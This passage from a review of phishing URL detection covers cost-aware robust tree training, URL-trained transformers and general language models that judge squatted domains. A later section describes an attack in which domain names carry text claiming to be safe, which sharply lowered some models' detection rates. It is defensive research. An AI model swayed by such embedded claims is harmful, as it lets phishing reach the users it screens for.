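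In this test, the detector was 93.95% accurate, compared with 88.08% for TransURL and 68.53% for URLBERT, neither of which used addresses. The paper's ordinary test is better evidence because it used recorded addresses. In that test, after training on the full dataset, the detector caught 92.6% of malicious URLs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while TransURL caught 70.2%. But the two models also process the URL text differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the address.

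### Training with a cost budget

A classifier can take manipulation costs into account during training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, propose a way to do this for models built from decision trees. The designer rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the attacker may move the feature:

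C(xⱼ) = [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]

Here xⱼ is the feature's true value, lⱼ is the most an attacker can subtract from it, and hⱼ is the most they can add. The two limits can differ. For example, an attacker can make a domain older by waiting, but can only get a younger one by registering a new domain.

A decision tree learns by trying thresholds and keeping the one that best separates malicious examples from benign ones. The cost-aware version first identifies the examples an attacker could move across each threshold. It then puts each of them on whichever side makes the separation worse, and keeps the threshold that separates best after these moves.

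In an invented case with six sites, phishers can wait up to 30 days and honest owners change nothing. Ordinary training would put the age threshold at 30 days, halfway between the oldest phishing site and the youngest honest one. Cost-aware training would put it at 220 days, halfway between the two youngest honest sites.

| Site | Age in days | Age after waiting | Flag if under 30 days | Flag if under 220 days |
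|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2 | 32 | missed | caught |
| Phishing | 5 | 35 | missed | caught |
| Phishing | 20 | 50 | missed | caught |
| Honest | 40 | 40 | passed | false alarm |
| Honest | 400 | 400 | passed | passed |
| Honest | 900 | 900 | passed | passed |

The 30-day threshold classifies all six sites correctly before attackers wait, but only three afterwards. The 220-day threshold classifies five correctly in both cases, but it wrongly flags an honest new site.

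Suppose the tree could use the number of hyphens instead. An attacker can pick a name without hyphens at no extra cost, so every phishing URL could cross any threshold within the budget. In the worst case, the hyphen count would not separate phishing URLs from legitimate ones at all, and the program would split on another feature.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same Twitter spam links as the study of monotonic models. They measured the attack cost by giving an attacker full knowledge of the model and finding the lowest-cost change that would get a spam link past it. Changing a feature whose cost was rated low counted twice as much as changing one rated negligible, and changing one rated medium counted four times as much. The attacker couldn't change features rated high.

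| Training | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Attack cost, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, small budget | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 times |
| Cost-aware, larger budget | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 times |
| Same small limit for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8.0 times |
| Same large limit for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 times |

The smaller budget looks like a better choice than the one that produced the 10.6-fold increase the paper highlights, because it achieved nearly the same increase with half as many false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was still more than double that of ordinary training, which would be a serious problem in a browser, where phishing is rare.

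The score adds up the changes in the features, each as a fraction of its largest value. Ordinary training scored 0.010 and the best cost-aware model scored 0.106, but this tenfold increase doesn't mean that an attack costs ten times as many dollars. A score of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one feature, which costs almost nothing to change, by about a tenth of its range. That could still be easy, depending on the feature.

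The ratings are also the designer's judgement, and they can go out of date. Chen and colleagues rate a new domain as cheaper than a new server, which is reasonable for a spammer who needs many servers, but a phisher with one page can put it on a free host and pay for neither.

The budget also limits each feature separately, but a phisher who breaks into a five-year-old business site changes the age, network and traffic history features in one step. To allow for that, the designer would have to let the attacker set all three together to values typical of a legitimate site, and the classifier could then gain little from any of them. Chen and colleagues leave shared budgets for groups of related features to future work.

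## Do language models read URLs better?

Large language models recognise many squatted URLs that ordinary string classifiers miss, because they have learned from general text which companies exist and which web addresses they use. They recognise the main domains of famous brands much better than the brands' other domains. They are also slower and more expensive, and a hacked site with an ordinary name gives them as little to recognise as any other string model.

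### One combosquat, two models

Take the invented address `hxxps://paypal-rimborso[.]example/`. "Rimborso" is Italian for refund, a common pretext in phishing.

| Part of the URL | What a lexical classifier can use | What a large language model can use |
|---|---|---|
| paypal | how often the word or its fragments occurred in phishing URLs | a payments company whose site is paypal.com |
| rimborso | probably nothing, if the training data was mostly English | the meaning of the word, and its use as a lure |
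| the hyphen | a count of one | a join between a brand and an added word |
| the registrable domain | a string with no known owner | a mismatch with paypal.com |

The lexical classifier's output depends on how PayPal's name was distributed in its training data. The language model can connect the brand, its real address and the lure even if no similar URL has ever been reported. It can still be wrong, because a legitimate domain can have the same structure. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) gives `paypal-prepaid[.]com` as an example of a domain that PayPal itself registered.

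Neither model can do much to detect a phishing page planted at `hxxps://oakfield-dentist[.]example/news/`. Similarly, if a brand launched after the language model's training ended, the model has no official address to compare with a squat of the brand's name, although a word such as "login" may still look suspicious.

The URL path sometimes helps a model recognize a phishing page on a hacked site. *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection* (Trikilis and Rashid, 2026) gives an example on an ordinary Australian business domain. The model put the chance of phishing at 35% after considering the domain, then raised it to 90% after considering the path, `/install/Docs/document.php`. The attacker could have removed that clue by choosing a plainer path.

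### Transformers trained on URLs

Pre-training on URLs alone gives a model a narrower kind of knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *URLBERT*, trained their transformer on three tasks before showing it any phishing labels. It had to predict hidden pieces of a URL, match two slightly altered versions of the same URL, and keep its predictions steady when small changes were made to the input vectors. Training minimised the sum

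loss = L(matching) + L(hidden pieces) + 10 × L(steadiness)

A model trained to predict hidden pieces of URLs can learn that ".com" usually follows "paypal", but it can learn that "rimborso" means refund only from URLs that contain the word. The steadiness task didn't protect URLBERT from unusual word breaks, since its detection rate fell more than that of the other four models in Tian and colleagues' hyphen test.

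*PMANet* instead starts from a general language model and continues its training on URLs. This avoids pre-training on URLs from scratch, which takes a lot of data and computing time, according to *TransURL*. *PMANet* reports an AUC of 0.9941 under attack, but AUC averages over all thresholds, so the model could still miss many malicious URLs at the low false-alarm rates a browser needs.

### General models with no URL training

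*LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues, 2024) gave general models one worked example and asked them to discuss and label 1,000 URLs from each of three public datasets. Trikilis and Rashid later used the same datasets, but had the model generate and answer one small question at a time, updating its estimate as it went. The process stops when the estimate is clearly high or low. If that hasn't happened after ten rounds, the URL is labelled as phishing.

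The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate and the share of warnings that are correct. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test data | URLTran, trained on the same source | URLTran, trained on either other source | GPT-4 Turbo, one example | Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX (2016) | 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
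| EBBU (2017) | 0.99 | 0.68 and 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HP (2022) | 0.99 | 0.67 and 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The general models scored lower than URLTran on test data from the dataset it was trained on, but higher on every other dataset. Some of URLTran's scores on the other datasets are extremely poor, given that flagging every URL in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67. Trikilis and Rashid say in their abstract that their method outperforms supervised models, but URLTran scored higher in all their own comparisons because they tested it only on data from its training dataset.

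This is the best evidence that general knowledge helps where trained classifiers are weakest. The measured benefit is probably too large, though, because the legitimate URLs in the datasets come from popular sites or top search results, which a language model is likely to know. The URLs are also older than the models, so some of them, or even their labels, could have been in the training data.

Rashid and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms tended to involve little-known domains, while the phishing pages it missed tended to be hosted by legitimate sites. Weaker models also made mistakes on famous domains. LLaMA 2 labelled a genuine American Express address as phishing, and its stated reason was that attackers had often imitated the company. String classifiers often make the same mistake.

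### False alarms and missing thresholds

Hasan tested three models on 10,000 URLs, half of them phishing, first with no examples and then with six. All three models have since been superseded. The paper's "recall" is the share of legitimate URLs labelled correctly, so the table below converts its results into miss rates and false-alarm rates.

| Model | Miss rate, no examples | Miss rate, six examples | False-alarm rate, no examples | False-alarm rate, six examples |
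|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 11.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

Hasan concludes that examples improve performance. They cut Grok's miss rate by almost three-quarters but more than doubled its false-alarm rate. In a smaller test of about 1,000 URLs, 100 of them phishing, the published scores imply that Grok missed 25 phishing URLs and raised 6 false alarms with one example, and missed 5 and raised about 80 with three examples.

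The examples therefore act like a threshold that nobody can set precisely. The models answered only 0 or 1, so an operator couldn't choose a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and accept the resulting detection rate. This matters most when phishing is rare. In Hasan's tests with 10 phishing URLs in 1,000, the best run caught 9 and raised 23 false alarms, so 28% of its warnings were right, compared with 7% in the worst run.

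### Finding squats in bulk

*DomainLynx* gives the language model more help. For each new host name, it uses vectors that represent the names to find the closest match among the 100,000 most popular domains. It then sends the model about 100 host names at a time, with the matching legitimate domains, and asks it to list the squats. Each batch includes four names with obvious answers. If the model gets any of these four wrong, or names a target that doesn't exist, the system runs the batch again.

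The table shows the share of known squats that two models detected, alone and with these additions. Both models are now out of date.

| Type of squat | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 in DomainLynx | Llama 3 70B alone | Llama 3 70B in DomainLynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquat | 77.8% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 57.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Changed top-level domain | 6.4% | 88.5% | 50.0% | 85.9% |
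| Combosquat | 30.7% | 81.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| All types | 49.5% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 94.7% |

Llama identified look-alike characters and combosquats with little help, and these are the two kinds of squatting that most easily evade edit-distance filters. But all 1,649 names in the test were squats of the 1,000 most popular sites, and at least five VirusTotal engines had already flagged each one. The test included no legitimate names, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate.

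A live test in January 2024 is harder to interpret. DomainLynx flagged 34,359 of 2.1 million new host names, about two and a half times as many as a set of older rules did. At least one VirusTotal engine also flagged 27.8% of DomainLynx's flagged names and 26.6% of the rules'. The researchers checked all the flagged names by hand and found no clear signs of legitimate services, but a legitimate site with no content yet would show none either.

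The older rules covered only the 1,000 most popular sites. They found 13,989 squats on those sites, while DomainLynx attributed 4,930 of its detections to them, so its advantage came entirely from less popular brands. For the top 1,000, DomainLynx either missed many squats or avoided many false matches, and the published figures don't show which.

### From resemblance to identity

Official-domain lookup replaces the question of whether a URL resembles past phishing with a question about identity. Write b(u) for the brand that a URL or its page presents, r(u) for its registrable domain, and D(b) for the set of domains that brand b uses. The rule is

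flag u if b(u) exists and r(u) is not in D(b(u))

The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) calls this brand-based detection. *PiMRef* (2025) applies the same idea to email by checking the sender's claimed identity against known facts. An attacker can't pass the check by rearranging letters, because a squatted domain that presents the brand is still outside D(b).

Older systems stored D(b) in a list. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, use GPT-3.5 in its place. Their system, PhishLLM, works on the loaded page:

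1. It converts the page's logo into a text description.
2. GPT-3.5 names the domain of the brand that the logo belongs to.
3. The system checks that this domain is live and that an image search for its logo returns a match.
4. If the page asks for credentials and its own domain is different, the page is suspicious.
5. The system clears the page anyway if Google has indexed its domain, unless the domain belongs to a web host.

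On popular sites, PhishLLM identified 65% of the brands, compared with 5% for a list of 277 brands. Without the third step, PhishLLM identified 74%, but only 78% of its answers were right.

In a test with 6,075 phishing pages and as many legitimate ones, PhishLLM detected 75% of the phishing pages with no false alarms. Systems with a fixed list detected at most 44%. The test made false alarms unlikely, because the legitimate sites were popular ones and PhishLLM's fifth step clears any site that Google has indexed. That step would also clear most hacked sites. Liu and colleagues exclude hacked sites from the attacks they consider.

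Other researchers have tried to build longer lists automatically. *KnowPhish* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers 20,000 brands. That is several times as many as phishers attack in a year, so the list could be long enough if it contained the right brands.

### Knowing all of a brand's domains

D(b) must also be complete, or the rule will flag the brand's own sites. Mashood and Nabeel asked four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a given domain belonged to a given brand, using 36 frequently imitated brands. From memory alone, the models rejected 74 to 92% of the domains that did belong to the brand.

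This happened even though the models knew something about the brands. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to list 50 domains that a brand owned, 82% of its answers were correct on average. But when judging a particular domain name, it nearly always answered "no" unless it was sure.

Registration records helped far more than web search, which often timed out. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 1,203 of the 1,498 brand-owned domains and only one of the 1,795 others. The test favours this method, since the researchers had used the same kind of records to decide which domains the brands owned. In practice, privacy services hide many owners' names.

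### Text written for the model

A language model processes the meaning of words, so an attacker can use the domain name to send it a message. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) measured the effect of short claims that a name is safe or approved. They built names from misspellings of 64 brands and added either a claim or a harmless phrase with the same number of letters and hyphens. They collected 622,080 judgments from five open-weight models.

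The effect varied greatly between models. With the brand's official domain in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.2% of the names with harmless phrases but only 44.8% of those that denied being a threat. Gemma 3 27B flagged every name in both groups. Without the official domain, Gemma's rates fell to 88.1% and 55.5%, respectively.

Claims of approval could make detection more likely. Without the official domain, they raised Llama's detection rate from 32.3% to 98.0%. Splitting the name into labelled parts reduced the harm from denials for Llama but more than doubled it for Gemma 3 12B, so a developer has to test the exact model and prompt.

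The models could recall the correct official domain for 54 to 61 of the 64 brands. A safer design would ask the model only which brand a name resembles and use ordinary code to compare the domains. Text in the name could still mislead the model about the brand, but it couldn't stop the code from detecting that two domains differ.

Larger models may be harder to fool. *MalURLBench* (2026), which tests AI agents with disguised malicious URLs, found that attacks succeeded less often against larger models. That trend is based on only six models, most of them old.

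### Coverage, speed and cost

Many phishing URLs name no brand, so an identity check based on the URL alone has nothing to check. For these URLs, a language model has only the same kinds of clue as a lexical classifier, such as odd paths and lure words, though it works in more languages. PhishLLM takes the brand from the page instead, which requires loading the page first. Adding other signals doesn't fully solve the problem. The stage that combines signals in the pipeline by Ismail and colleagues caught all the fresh phishing in one test but only 74.7% of subtle lures on generic domains.

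The cost also rises steeply as a system takes in more evidence.

| System | What it examines | Average time per item | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues' decision trees | URL | 1.6 milliseconds | not reported |
| DomainLynx with Llama 3 70B | host name, in batches | 62 milliseconds | $27 |
| PhishLLM with GPT-3.5 | whole page | 3.2 seconds | $6,140 |

The last two rows use prices from 2024 or earlier. At DomainLynx's rate, checking the 10 billion URLs and files that Safe Browsing assesses each day would cost about $270,000 a day. Small models run on an organisation's own computers avoid per-query fees and keep private links in-house, but *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) found that they still performed worse than large commercial models.

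Both views of language models have some support. General knowledge fixes a weakness of lexical classifiers, which can't tell a brand's domain from an imitation without a list. But it also makes detection depend on which brands the model's knowledge covers, how completely it covers their domains, and how many queries the operator can afford. Cost is the easiest of these to reduce. If a fast string model sent the language model only the most suspicious 2% of URLs, the daily bill in the example would fall to about $5,500. However, the language model would then never receive the squats that the string model failed to flag, for which its knowledge would be most useful.
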